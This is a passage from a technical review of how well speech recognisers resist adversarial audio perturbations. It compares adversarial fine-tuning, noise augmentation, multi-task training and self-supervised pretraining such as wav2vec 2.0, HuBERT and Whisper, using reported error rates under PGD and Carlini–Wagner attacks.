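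*TransferBreaker* provides the strongest evidence, because it used the same 30 hours of speech in each language for ordinary and adversarial fine-tuning. Clean WER was higher after adversarial fine-tuning in all 12 combinations of recogniser and language, averaging 20.3% compared with 16.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. The increase ranged from 0.3 percentage points for Whisper large-v3 turbo to 6.6 for wav2vec 2.0, both in Portuguese. Each figure comes from a single run, but chance is unlikely to explain an increase in all 12 combinations.

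Even so, every adversarially fine-tuned recogniser beat the public model it started from, which had an average clean WER of 24.5%. Adversarial training cancelled about half of the improvement from fine-tuning. An organisation that adapts a public recogniser to its own language could accept this loss more easily than one whose recogniser already works well.

### Why the results differ

Weak baselines explain at most some of the gains. The TED-LIUM result has no proper baseline, but GPAT improved a Conformer that already had a WER of 2.3%. Huq and colleagues' recogniser started at a WER of 28.8% and got worse, so a weak baseline doesn't guarantee a gain either.

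Another possibility is that adversarial examples act as regularisation, which stops a network from memorising a small training set. GPAT's results fit this moderately well, since its relative gain was larger with 100 hours of speech than with 960 for three of the four recognisers, most clearly the Transformer. But a small training set isn't enough to produce a gain, because *TransferBreaker* used even less speech and found a loss. Its own method, a variant of adversarial fine-tuning, also raised the clean WER of Whisper medium from 15.8% to 17.6% in Finnish and from 20.7% to 22.1% in Vietnamese, with under three hours of recordings in each language.

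Mixing clean recordings into training doesn't by itself determine whether accuracy on clean speech falls. *TransferBreaker* mixed them in and still found a loss, while WAPAT trained only on altered representations and found none. The proportions do matter. With *TransferBreaker*'s own method in Polish, giving the altered recordings two, four and six times the weight of the clean ones produced clean WERs of 11.5%, 12.0% and 13.2% for Whisper medium, compared with 9.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. Going from four to six raised clean WER by 1.2 points without improving protection against attacks transferred from the public model.

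Training for longer recovered little of the lost clean accuracy. Extending standard adversarial fine-tuning from four to eight epochs lowered WER on clean Polish speech from 12.9% to 12.5% for Whisper medium and from 17.3% to 17.0% for wav2vec 2.0.

The effect of perturbation size is harder to isolate, because some studies apply the budget to waveforms and others to features or phoneme representations. Qi and colleagues tried budgets of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.015, and clean WER was 3.32% each time. None of the security studies both varied the training budget and reported the effect on clean WER.

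*TransferBreaker* separates the size of a perturbation from how closely it fits the recogniser, because it used the same 22 dB limit for perturbations from the frozen public model and for fresh perturbations. The table averages results for Whisper medium and wav2vec 2.0 over Polish and Portuguese, and its last column gives results for an attacker with full access to the finished recogniser.

| Fine-tuning | Clean WER | WER under direct attack |
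|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.5% | not measured |
| Perturbations from the frozen model | 16.1% | 65.6% |
| Fresh perturbations | 18.2% | 57.6% |
| The paper's own method | 17.0% | 57.8% |

Fresh perturbations nearly doubled the loss of accuracy on clean speech, from 2.6 to 4.7 points, although they were no louder. The loss therefore depends on how much a perturbation harms the current recogniser as well as on its size. This may be why GPAT, which penalises large changes but does not search for the most harmful one, avoids the loss.

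### Is there an unavoidable trade-off?

*TransferBreaker* attributes its loss of accuracy on clean speech to the trade-off between accuracy and robustness known from image classification. The most informative details of an input can also be the easiest to attack. Suppose a recogniser can tell "f" from "s" by two cues. A strong cue is right 95% of the time, and no allowed perturbation can hide it. A faint cue is right 99% of the time, but an attacker can reverse it. Ordinary training leads the model to rely on the faint cue, giving 99% accuracy on clean speech and 1% under attack. Adversarial training leads it to rely on the strong cue, giving 95% in both cases, a loss of four points on clean speech.

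Background noise masks faint cues, so a recogniser that relies on strong cues should do worse on clean speech and better on noisy speech. Sun and colleagues, who were not considering attackers, found this pattern in 2018, and *TransferBreaker* found it in 2026 with its own method. The table shows WER in Polish after ordinary fine-tuning and after the *TransferBreaker* method, for clean speech, speech with babble (many voices at once) at 15 dB, and speech compressed as in a mobile phone call.

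| Recogniser | Clean | Babble | Phone compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 9.6% → 12.0% | 12.9% → 13.2% | 17.8% → 15.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 12.2% → 16.8% | 22.6% → 20.7% | 29.1% → 25.1% |
| MMS | 8.9% → 10.7% | 15.6% → 14.1% | 20.1% → 17.2% |

WER fell in five of the six degraded conditions and rose in all three clean ones. Much of the apparent conflict between the two groups of studies may therefore come from how much of their test speech was noisy. This can't explain GPAT, which improved results on LibriSpeech's clean set too.

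The loss of accuracy on clean speech may be avoidable. People can transcribe speech that contains quiet perturbations, so the sound still carries enough information to identify the correct words, and a recogniser could in principle be both accurate and robust. The loss would then be due to what present networks learn from the data they have. The method proposed in *TransferBreaker* protected against direct attack as well as standard adversarial fine-tuning did, with a clean WER 1.2 points lower. At least a quarter of the standard method's increase in clean WER was therefore avoidable, though training took 1.8 times as long.

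More accurate recognisers are not generally easier to attack. *Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness* (2024) compared recognisers of several designs and found no clear connection between their clean WER and the success rate of a targeted Carlini–Wagner attack. This comparison between recognisers does not rule out that adversarial training could make a single recogniser more robust but less accurate on clean speech.

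The 2023 methods are the best evidence that adversarial examples can improve clean accuracy, but neither Qi and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested their recognisers against attacks. GPAT may have avoided the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, or it may have kept its clean accuracy by providing very little protection. Running PGD on a GPAT-trained Conformer and on an ordinary one would help to show which is true.

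## Noise augmentation and multi-task training as cheaper alternatives

Noise augmentation adds everyday noise and echo to the training recordings and changes their speed. Multi-task training trains the recogniser on several tasks at once. Both have made it somewhat harder for an attacker to make a recogniser output a chosen sentence, and neither requires computing attacks during training. They need little extra computation and do little or no harm to accuracy on clean speech, but their effects are uneven, and neither has clearly kept transcripts correct against an attacker who has the model's weights.

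### Noise, echo and changes of speed

Engineers often train speech recognisers on distorted recordings so that they work better in real rooms and streets. In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) tested whether this also helps against adversarial attacks. Some earlier research on images had linked robustness to distortion with robustness to attacks, while other research had found the two independent.

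They used four recognisers from SpeechBrain, an open speech toolkit. One puts a small CTC network on top of wav2vec 2.0. Two are sequence-to-sequence recognisers with attention, which use vocabularies of 5,000 and 1,000 word pieces and different language models. The fourth is a transformer. Pizzi and colleagues trained each design in three ways on 100 hours of LibriSpeech:

- on the original recordings
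- with some recordings slowed down or sped up by 5%
- with the same speed changes, background sounds at random volumes, and echo on a tenth of the files

They then ran a targeted Carlini–Wagner attack of up to 3,000 steps on 300 recordings per recogniser, with full access to the weights. They counted an attack as successful only if the output matched the target sentence exactly. The table compares training on the original recordings with training on the full mixture. The last column shows how far the perturbation's peak lay below the speech's peak, so a lower number means a louder perturbation.

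| Recogniser | Clean WER | WER in noise | Successful attacks | Attack below speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 3.1% → 3.0% | 5.4% → 5.1% | 100% → 100% | 35.4 → 35.4 dB |
| Sequence-to-sequence, 5,000 pieces | 8.2% → 8.6% | 19.5% → 11.5% | 88.3% → 74.0% | 27.2 → 23.9 dB |
| Sequence-to-sequence, 1,000 pieces | 9.2% → 10.0% | 21.1% → 14.4% | 98.3% → 96.0% | 42.0 → 37.7 dB |
| Transformer | 9.9% → 8.5% | 19.9% → 18.9% | 100% → 100% | 56.3 → 54.9 dB |

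Noise augmentation helped the recogniser with 5,000 word pieces most. The attack failed on 43 more of the 300 recordings, too many to be explained by the choice of recordings, and the perturbations were about 1.5 times as large. With the 1,000-piece recogniser, only seven more attacks failed, which could be chance, but the perturbations were 1.6 times as large. The transformer gained almost nothing, as the attack found its first working perturbation after an average of 20 steps with augmentation and 19 without it.

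Even the best of these results would not help a user much. On the recogniser with 5,000 pieces, target WER rose from 5.5% to 14.9%, so the recogniser still output about six in seven of the attacker's words.

Training wav2vec 2.0 with speed changes alone nearly doubled the size of the perturbation an attacker needed and raised the number of steps to the first success from 155 to 343. When the training also included noise and echo, both figures returned to their original levels. There is no obvious reason why noise would cancel the protection, so two training runs of the same recogniser can probably differ by this much. That makes the smaller shifts for the sequence-to-sequence recognisers less certain too, although both moved in the same direction.

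The choice of recogniser mattered far more than the augmentation. Without any augmentation, a successful attack on the transformer was 29 dB quieter, relative to the speech, than one on the recogniser with 5,000 pieces, a 28-fold difference in amplitude.

The linear classifier described earlier suggests why noise training should gain only a few decibels. On ten seconds of speech, an attack on it had a 400-fold advantage over random noise, or 52 dB. The classifier's tolerance to both depends on its margin divided by the overall size of its weights. If training on noise doubles that ratio, the classifier withstands 6 dB more of each, and the attacker's 52 dB advantage stays the same. Real recognisers are not linear, but the two that improved most in noise were also the two that clearly required louder attacks when trained on the full mixture.

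*Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, the later version of this work, adds two attacks that do not need the recogniser's weights. The Alzantot attack is a genetic algorithm that tries random changes, keeps the most harmful ones and combines them. The Kenansville attack removes faint parts of the sound that listeners hardly miss. The paper again concludes that augmented recognisers tend to be more robust. Its demonstration page gives examples for a sequence-to-sequence recogniser.

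In one Alzantot example, the speaker says "Why fade these children of the spring". At the same noise level, the recogniser trained without augmentation transcribed this as "Life they these children of this earth" (57% WER), and the one trained on the full mixture transcribed it as "Don't feed these children of the spring" (29% WER). On a second sentence, their WERs were 58% and 33%.

The two Kenansville examples are harder to interpret because the attack changed the sound by different amounts for different recognisers. For one sentence, full augmentation cut WER from 42% to 17%, but the attack had also removed less of the sound. For the other sentence, WER fell from 20% to 10% even though the attack had removed more.

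These few example sentences probably make the method look more effective than it is. The fully augmented recogniser avoided the target sentence in all three Carlini–Wagner examples on the page, but in the 2024 averages the attack succeeded at least 74% of the time.

### Training the encoder on several tasks

In 2022, Das and Chau tried multi-task training, expecting that an encoder trained for several tasks would learn features that are harder to attack. The idea had shown some success with images. They started with a public Conformer in which a CTC output layer and an attention decoder each produce text from the same encoder. They added a third part that averages the encoder's output over the whole recording and classifies the speaker's accent as American or Indian. They then fine-tuned these parts in different combinations on about 260,000 clips from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of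 volunteers' recordings.

The training loss is a weighted sum:

a · [ c · CTC loss + (1 − c) · decoder loss ] + (1 − a) · accent loss

The weight a is the share given to transcription, and c is the CTC layer's part of that share. With a = 0.7 and c = 0.5, the CTC layer and the decoder get 35% each and the accent task gets 30%. After training, the recogniser can combine the CTC layer's scores with the decoder's or use the decoder's alone.

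The attack was targeted PGD with full access to the model's weights, run on about 1,000 test clips. Its budget of 2 limited the perturbation's total size rather than the change to each sample. On a five-second clip with an RMS of 0.06, that is an SNR of about 19 dB if the samples run from −1 to 1. The target sentences were lorem ipsum, a mock-Latin filler text. The table shows target WER, so higher is better for the defender. The rows that combine the CTC layer with the decoder use c = 0.5, and those with the accent task use a = 0.7.

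| Trained together | In use | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC only | CTC | 37.5% | 15.2% | 7.1% |
| Decoder only | Decoder | 93.4% | 72.3% | 49.8% |
| CTC and decoder | Both | 61.6% | 37.5% | 20.4% |
| CTC and decoder | Decoder | 100.0% | 81.3% | 63.3% |
| Decoder and accent | Decoder | 97.6% | 78.1% | 57.8% |
| All three | Decoder | 100.7% | 85.1% | 67.0% |

Das and Chau report gains of up to 60 points, the difference between the first and last rows after 2,000 steps. Using an attention decoder instead of CTC, without multi-task training, accounts for 43 of those points. Training on all three tasks gained 17 points over the decoder alone.

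The CTC layer made the model more vulnerable whenever it helped choose the words. Das and Chau suggest this is because CTC tends to produce short, very confident peaks, so an attacker who creates false peaks can outweigh the decoder's scores. Giving the CTC layer less weight, in training and in use, increased the vulnerability. After 2,000 steps, target WER was 37% at c = 0.7 and 19% at c = 0.3, perhaps because a less trained layer is easier to manipulate.

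The mock Latin may exaggerate the gap between CTC and the decoder. Unlike CTC, an attention decoder predicts each word piece partly from the ones before it, so a decoder trained on English should be harder to push into outputting Latin-looking text than English text. An attacker who wanted a plausible English command might find the decoder easier to fool than the table suggests.

Training with the CTC layer improved robustness more than training with the accent task. Adding the layer to the decoder raised target WER by 13.5 points after 2,000 steps, and adding the accent task as well raised it by another 3.8. The accent task didn't always help, and at c = 0.3 it lowered target WER from 60.2% to 56.6%. Without the CTC layer, giving the accent task 10% of the weight lowered target WER by 2.5 points, 30% raised it by 8, and 50% made almost no difference. Das and Chau's conclusion that semantically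 diverse tasks "consistently" make attacks harder is therefore too strong.

Some of the protection from multi-task training is only a delay. For the recogniser trained on all three tasks, target WER was still falling at 2,000 steps, having dropped almost seven points over the last 500 to reach 67%. By linear interpolation between the published results, the recogniser trained with only a decoder would have reached 67% after roughly 1,200 steps. Multi-task training therefore made the attacker run about 1.7 times as many steps, which is a minor obstacle to someone preparing a single recording.

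When the recogniser ran without its CTC layer, the attack also left that layer out and used only the decoder's loss. An attacker with the complete trained model could still compute gradients through the CTC layer, which is much easier to attack. Because the CTC layer and the decoder share an encoder, a perturbation that makes the CTC layer output the target sentence might also mislead the decoder. Deleting the CTC layer would not rule this out, because an attacker with the encoder could train a new one. Until someone tests this attack, the results for recognisers with the CTC layer switched off are best read as upper limits on robustness.

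Multi-task training reduced WER on clean speech slightly, from 16.6% with the decoder alone to 15.9% when the decoder shared the encoder with an accent task that had 20% of the weight. WER with CTC alone was 20.9%.

### Comparison with adversarial training

Noise augmentation and multi-task training need one forward and backward pass for each weight update, whereas adversarial training with PGD-7 needs about eight. They add little other computation, since mixing a street recording into a clip takes very little work and an accent classifier is tiny compared with the encoder. Das and Chau wanted to save computation in training and also to avoid defences that clean the audio first, since these slow down every transcription. Pizzi and colleagues expected adversarial training to leave many blind spots in data with as many dimensions as speech.

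The reported effects cannot be used to rank the methods because the attack setups differed. Adversarial training raised target WER by 50 points in Joshi and colleagues' test with PGD-500, compared with 17 points for multi-task training under PGD-2000 and at most nine for noise augmentation under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

One obstacle to comparing the three experiments is that they use different kinds of attack. PGD has a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, so a recogniser can withstand the attack because the perturbation isn't allowed to be louder. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no such fixed limit, so it should nearly always succeed, and the more useful measure is how loud the perturbation had to be. Pizzi and colleagues' figure of three or four decibels therefore has no equivalent in the other two experiments.

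The starting points differ just as much. After 500 steps, Das and Chau's recogniser with only a decoder and no defence had a target WER of 93%, slightly above the 91% that Joshi and colleagues reached with adversarial fine-tuning. The experiments used different training losses, speech, target sentences and perturbation limits, any of which could explain why the undefended recogniser appears more robust. Joshi and colleagues' defended recogniser also added random noise to incoming audio, so adversarial training wasn't responsible for the whole 50 points.

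The most serious gap in the evidence is how well noise augmentation and multi-task training preserve the speaker's actual words under attack. In Joshi and colleagues' test, adversarial fine-tuning lowered WER against the true transcript from 98% to 69%. Das and Chau report equivalent trends on that measure but give no figures, and Pizzi and colleagues scored the Carlini–Wagner attack only against the attacker's sentence. A captioning company therefore has little evidence that either method would protect its transcripts from an attacker who has the model's weights.

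The three methods can be combined. A training program can add café noise to a recording, compute an attack on the noisy recording, and update the decoder, the CTC layer and the accent classifier together. Neither Das and Chau nor Pizzi and colleagues tried this, so it is unclear whether the gains would add up or whether adversarial training already provides most of what the other two methods offer.

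## Self-supervised pretraining under direct attack

Self-supervised pretraining seems to make speech recognisers harder to disrupt with short attacks, but it has not stopped long ones. In one experiment, a 5,000-step attack made every pretrained recogniser output exactly the sentence the attackers wanted. Like noise augmentation and multi-task training, pretraining does not expose the model to attacks. Engineers use it mainly to build good recognisers from little transcribed speech.

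### Learning from speech without transcripts

*Characterizing the Adversarial Vulnerability of Speech Self-Supervised Learning* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) describes the two best-known pretraining methods, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. In both, a convolutional network turns the waveform into a sequence of vectors. During training, some of these vectors are hidden, and a transformer uses the rest to infer what is missing.

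The methods differ in what the transformer has to predict. wav2vec 2.0 also converts each vector into a quantised one, built from a limited set of learned values. At each hidden position, the transformer must pick out the true quantised vector from a group that also contains distractors from elsewhere in the recording. The loss is

−log [ e^(s/κ) ÷ Σ e^(s′/κ) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity between the transformer's output and the true vector, and the sum covers the similarities s′ of all the candidates, including the true one. The constant κ sets how strongly small differences in similarity count. If κ is 0.1 and the similarities are 0.8 for the true vector and 0.5 and 0.2 for two distractors, the true vector gets a probability of 95% and the loss is 0.05.

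HuBERT turns the task into classification. A clustering algorithm first groups the frames of all the recordings by their MFCCs, and each frame's group number becomes its label. The transformer learns to predict the labels of the hidden frames. After a round of training, the transformer's features describe speech better than MFCCs do, so the algorithm clusters those features instead, and the transformer is trained again on the new labels.

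Neither method needs transcripts for pretraining. To make a recogniser, engineers add a layer that outputs letters and fine-tune the network on transcribed speech, usually with the CTC loss.

Self-supervised pretraining might make a network more robust for three reasons. The network can learn from far more speech than anyone could transcribe. It also learns to fill gaps from context, so it might correct a damaged sound using the sounds around it. Its training targets are coarse categories, which should teach it to ignore fine differences between recordings.

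But the network never trains on an attack. Pretraining marks the positions it hides, whereas an adversarial perturbation slightly changes every position and marks none of them. The quantised vectors and cluster labels don't block an attack either, because they are used only as training targets, not when the finished recogniser transcribes speech.

### The evidence in favour

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2025) tested many public recognisers on 114 kinds of difficult speech, from echo and accents to deliberate attacks. One of the attacks was untargeted PGD with full access to each recogniser, at SNRs of 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB. The table shows how many percentage points this attack added to WER on LibriSpeech's audiobooks and TED-LIUM's talks, averaged over the four SNRs.

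| Recogniser | Training and design | Both datasets | LibriSpeech | TED-LIUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | Pretrained, CTC | 31 | 44 | 18 |
| HuBERT XL | Pretrained, CTC | 37 | 54 | 19 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, more data | Pretrained, CTC | 41 | 58 | 24 |
| Whisper large | Supervised, encoder-decoder | 54 | 44 | 64 |
| DeepSpeech | Supervised, CTC | 57 | 63 | 52 |
| Canary | Supervised, encoder-decoder | – | 62 | – |
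| Parakeet CTC | Supervised, CTC | 71 | – | – |

Canary and Parakeet are Nvidia's recognisers. Parakeet's 71 points have no published breakdown by dataset.

Shah and colleagues concluded that wav2vec models were the most robust to adversarial attacks. In the combined column, wav2vec 2.0 large led Whisper large by more than 20 points, but the whole lead came from the talks. On audiobooks, both models had a WER of about 47% under attack, and HuBERT XL did worse than Whisper.

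The attack raised the WER of the benchmark's six English wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT recognisers by 44 to 61 points on audiobooks, but by only 14 to 24 points on talks. It is hard to see why talks were less affected. All six recognisers have a higher clean WER on talks (14% to 19%) than on audiobooks (2% to 4%), and a recogniser that is already less confident about the words should be easier to push into mistakes. The attack may have worked badly on the talk recordings, but the paper doesn't say how many steps the attack used.

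Other results in the benchmark also make the lead look fragile. In Spanish, a large wav2vec 2.0 recogniser lost 71 points and Whisper large lost 65. A smaller wav2vec 2.0 lost only 34, but it got a quarter of the words wrong even without an attack.

Shah and colleagues also computed a single perturbation for each recogniser and added it to every recording. On LibriSpeech, this raised the WER of wav2vec 2.0 large by 29 points and that of Whisper large by only 3. On talks, the increases were 4 and 9 points respectively. Such a perturbation would be more useful for disrupting recognition of live speech than one made for a single recording, since an attacker can prepare it before anyone speaks.

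### Pretraining or CTC?

Most of the pretrained recognisers in the benchmark use CTC, so CTC rather than pretraining could explain their results. Shah and colleagues found that CTC recognisers as a group resisted attacks better than encoder-decoders, but wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT make up much of the CTC group, so pretraining could also explain that difference.

Parakeet CTC is the main evidence against CTC as the explanation. According to the benchmark, it was trained on 64,000 hours of transcribed speech without self-supervised pretraining, and its WER rose by 71 points. The WER of its sister model, a transducer, rose by 69 points. DeepSpeech also uses CTC without pretraining, and its WER on LibriSpeech rose by 63 points, more than that of any of the six pretrained CTC recognisers.

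Pretraining alone doesn't guarantee a good result either. SpeechT5, an encoder-decoder that learned from unlabelled speech and text, lost 106 points on LibriSpeech and 91 on talks, the largest losses of any English recogniser with scores on both datasets. It also transcribed clean talks poorly, with a WER of 37%, so vulnerability to attack may not have been its only problem.

More pretraining data did not help either. The wav2vec 2.0 large model with the best overall result was pretrained on only LibriSpeech's 960 hours. A version pretrained on 60,000 hours lost 14 points more on LibriSpeech, although its fine-tuning also differed and included transcripts produced by an earlier recogniser. Another version, pretrained on 63,000 hours of more varied speech, lost 17 points more.

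The fairest test would train one network with and without pretraining and attack both versions in the same way. None of these comparisons comes close, because the recognisers differ in size, input, data and accuracy all at once. The combination of pretraining and CTC did well under this attack, but the benchmark can't separate the effects of the two.

### Longer attacks succeed every time

In March 2022, Olivier and Raj attacked seven recognisers on LibriSpeech, three of them based on wav2vec 2.0. They ran a targeted Carlini–Wagner attack of up to 5,000 steps on 100 recordings. They also ran a genetic attack, which uses trial and error instead of gradients, at about 20 dB.

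| Recogniser | Clean WER | Exact target produced | SNR of the targeted attack | WER under genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, encoder-decoder | 5.0% | 66% | 14 dB | 25.5% |
| LSTM, CTC | 6.2% | 91% | 23 dB | 24.3% |
| Transformer, encoder-decoder | 4.1% | 100% | 37 dB | 21.6% |
| Transformer, CTC | 5.9% | 100% | 40 dB | 20.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, fine-tuned on 100 hours | 6.3% | 100% | 35 dB | 13.2% |
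| wav2vec 2.0 base, fine-tuned on 960 hours | 3.5% | 100% | 35 dB | 16.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 2.9% | 100% | 32 dB | 11.1% |

The attack always succeeded against wav2vec 2.0 recognisers. It needed perturbations 1.3 to 2.5 times as large as those for the supervised transformers, but this is a minor obstacle, since an SNR of 32 to 35 dB is still within Olivier and Raj's range for imperceptible noise. Attacking the older LSTMs, which had no pretraining, required far more noise.

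HuBERT is vulnerable too. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) reports that perturbations at 30 dB, computed on the model under attack, reach a targeted word-level success rate of 87% for HuBERT large and 88% for wav2vec 2.0 large.

Pretraining did help against the genetic attack, which raised WER by 7 to 13 points for the wav2vec 2.0 recognisers and by 15 to 20 points for the others. Misleading gradients cannot explain this difference, because the attack doesn't use gradients. However, the attack is weak against full sentences, and even the worst-affected recogniser got three-quarters of the words right.

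### How PGD can miss what a longer attack finds

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because PGD works within a fixed limit on how loud the noise can be and Carlini–Wagner does not. If fooling one recogniser takes slightly louder noise than fooling others, it could score better under PGD and still be fooled by Carlini–Wagner every time.

But that isn't enough to explain the benchmark's figure for wav2vec 2.0 large on LibriSpeech, an average rise in WER of 44 points. Olivier and Raj made what is evidently the same public model output unrelated sentences at an average of 32 dB. An unrelated sentence means a WER of about 100%, or a rise of 97 points. Perturbations that harmful therefore exist well within the benchmark's budgets at 10 and 20 dB, and for many recordings at 30 dB too. If PGD had found them at 10 and 20 dB and done no damage at the other two levels, the average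 rise would have been about 48 points. With 30 dB included, it would have been up to 73. By this rough calculation, the benchmark's attack must have missed many of these perturbations.

One reason may be that PGD raises the loss, and a higher loss does not always mean more wrong words. Suppose a recogniser assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of two correct words. If the loss is the sum of the negative logarithms, it starts at 0.21. An attack that lowers only the first probability, to one in a million, raises the loss to 13.9 but gets only one word wrong. An attack that lowers both to 0.1 raises the loss to only 4.6, though it probably gets both words wrong. The first attack is better by PGD's objective. A targeted attack can't succeed by making one word very unlikely, because its loss approaches zero only when every part of the target sentence becomes likely.

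Carlini–Wagner is also less constrained early in its search, because it lowers its cap on loudness only after finding a perturbation that works. PGD has to stay within its final budget from the first step, where the loss may be nearly flat or the gradient may point in an unhelpful direction. In Olivier and Raj's experiment, PGD ran for 100 steps and Carlini–Wagner for 5,000.

The choice of attack can reverse which model appears more robust. Olivier and Raj found transformers harder to attack than LSTMs with PGD but easier with Carlini–Wagner. They suggest that the depth of encoder-decoders may hide useful gradients from PGD, though they don't apply this to wav2vec 2.0. Whatever the cause, a low WER under PGD is weak evidence that pretraining itself makes a recogniser robust.

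### Attacks on the features themselves

Engineers often freeze a pretrained network and train only a small model on top of it for each task. An attacker may know the public network but not the task it is used for. In 2021, Wu and colleagues tested how much harm such an attacker could do, using wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT on nine speech tasks.

Their attack needs no labels. If z is the average of the network's layers for the original recording, it takes repeated steps that increase

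‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖

while limiting the change to each sample. They attacked 100 recordings per task, evidently ones that each system had handled correctly, since the clean WER was 0% and clean accuracy on the classification tasks was 100%. The table compares the attack with random noise of the same loudness.

| Task and measure | wav2vec 2.0: noise → attack | HuBERT: noise → attack |
|---|---|---|
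| Transcription, WER | 0.5% → 19.2% | 0.1% → 26.8% |
| Keyword, accuracy | 98.7% → 65.7% | 99.7% → 64.3% |
| Intent of a command, accuracy | 93.7% → 55.7% | 99.7% → 69.7% |
| Speaker's identity, accuracy | 97.7% → 81.3% | 98.7% → 76.3% |
| Speaker's emotion, accuracy | 95.7% → 79.3% | 99.0% → 78.3% |

The same kind of perturbation damaged performance on every task, although the attacker knew nothing about the task. In the transcription test, it moved wav2vec 2.0's features by an average of 81% of their length, while random noise moved them by 30%. So pretraining had not made the network's features stable. In a listening test, five people tried to match a recording to its identical copy rather than to its attacked or original counterpart. They were right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

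An attacker who also knows the task does much better. At 30 dB, Mousavi and colleagues reduced keyword accuracy to between 5.5% and 7.5% for frozen wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM networks. Speaker identification accuracy fell below 1% for all three, and the pretraining method made little difference.

### Whisper and the limits of scale

OpenAI instead trained Whisper on about 680,000 hours of transcribed speech, without adding artificial noise. Later in 2022, Olivier and Raj compared Whisper's multilingual versions with a transformer trained only on LibriSpeech. They added white noise as loud as the speech (0 dB) and separately ran 200 steps of untargeted PGD on 75 recordings.

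| Recogniser | Weights | White noise, 0 dB | PGD, 40 dB | PGD, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech transformer | 165 million | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% |
| Whisper tiny | 39 million | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% |
| Whisper base | 74 million | 77.9% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| Whisper small | 244 million | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Whisper medium | 769 million | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% |
| Whisper large | 1.55 billion | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |

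For Whisper large, a perturbation at 40 dB did slightly more damage than white noise with a hundred times its amplitude.

Whisper small is the Whisper version closest to the LibriSpeech transformer in size and clean accuracy. It made far fewer errors in white noise, but under attack at 40 dB the two models' error rates were within two points of each other. Olivier and Raj concluded that Whisper's training had not improved its resistance to untargeted attacks. Larger versions resisted better. All versions learned from the same speech, so the improvement must come from the extra weights or the accuracy that comes with them.

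Targeted attacks were somewhat less successful. They made the LibriSpeech transformer produce the target sentence every time, and the multilingual Whispers between 53% and 82% of the time. On Whisper large, the attack worked on 14 of 17 recordings, at an average of 27 dB. That average is odd, because the paper says it counts only attacks above 30 dB as successes. The attack on wav2vec 2.0 large succeeded every time at 32 dB, so it looks easier, contrary to the benchmark's overall ranking. However, the Whisper attack ran for at most 2,000 steps instead of 5,000.

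Multilingual Whisper is also vulnerable because it identifies the language before it transcribes. Olivier and Raj attacked only the language identification, using 30 steps of PGD at 45 dB, a quieter perturbation than any in the table. WER rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, two languages with little training data. A single perturbation applied to all recordings, at about 40 dB, raised WER by 20 to 40 points in every language they tested. Whisper large's good result against universal perturbations in the benchmark may therefore mean only that the benchmark used an attack on the wrong part of the system.

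Whisper's tolerance of random noise can still help a defence that adds such noise to the incoming audio, as Joshi and colleagues' did. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 cut Whisper base's WER under PGD at 40 dB from 80.4% to 21.4%, but raised its clean WER from 3.4% to 9.6%. At 0.03, both WERs were higher than at 0.02. Olivier and Raj don't report averaging the attack's gradients over the random noise, so a better attack might raise the WER further.

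### Making the pretrained network itself robust

Pretraining and adversarial training don't have to be alternatives. Mousavi and colleagues added a stage of adversarial training between pretraining and the eventual task. It needs no labels, and its attack resembles the one from 2021 in trying to move the network's features as far as possible. The objective is

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of M(d₁, …, d_L) + λ · P ]

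Here d₁ to d_L measure how far the attack moves each layer's output, relative to that output's usual size. M is a smooth version of the maximum, so training concentrates on the layers whose outputs move most. The penalty P measures how far the new network's features for clean speech have drifted from the original network's, and λ sets its weight.

Stabilising every layer matters because each later task uses its own mixture of layers. When Mousavi and colleagues stabilised only the last layer, robust accuracy on wav2vec 2.0 rose by an average of 23 points over four tasks, compared with 44 when they stabilised all the layers. Without the penalty P, the features moved even less under attack, but clean accuracy fell by 21 points, because a network can keep its features steady by discarding information.

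They pretrained the network on 100 hours of unlabelled speech using ten-step PGD at 30 dB, then froze it. For each task, they trained a linear classifier on clean recordings and adjusted it to widen the margins between labels. The table shows keyword accuracy.

| Network | Clean: original → stabilised | Under attack: original → stabilised |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 95.2% → 92.3% | 5.5% → 67.4% |
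| HuBERT large | 94.2% → 91.2% | 5.9% → 69.4% |
| WavLM large | 96.1% → 93.1% | 7.5% → 71.6% |

Adversarial training of the whole wav2vec 2.0 network for the keyword task reached 82.9%, about 15 points higher than the general-purpose version. However, the general-purpose version takes less time in total when there are two or more tasks. Its stabilising stage took 18.9 hours on one graphics card and each task added 0.4 hours, while full adversarial training took 10.7 hours per task.

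It is an open question whether stable features would protect a transcript and not just a single label. The difficulties of long sentences described earlier suggest a smaller gain for transcripts.

### Pretraining and adversarial training under one attack

Comparing the two methods properly would require running the same attacks on four versions of a recogniser: one with neither method, two with one method each, and one with both. No such test appears to have been published for transcription.

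*TransferBreaker* reports that under a direct attack at 27 dB, the public wav2vec 2.0 had a WER of 102% in Polish and 117% in Portuguese, so pretraining had given it no useful protection. After adversarial fine-tuning, the figures were 54% and 62%. Part of that improvement may come simply from fine-tuning on recordings that the public model had not been trained on. Every recogniser in the experiment was pretrained on a very large speech collection, so the results can't show what adversarial training would have achieved without that pretraining.

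The keyword experiment by Guimarães and colleagues comes closest to a complete comparison. Under attack, wav2vec 2.0 had 9.4% accuracy after ordinary training and 93.8% after adversarial training. Compared with the small networks without pretraining, pretraining alone added at most six or seven points and adversarial training alone added more than 75, though the networks also differed greatly in size.

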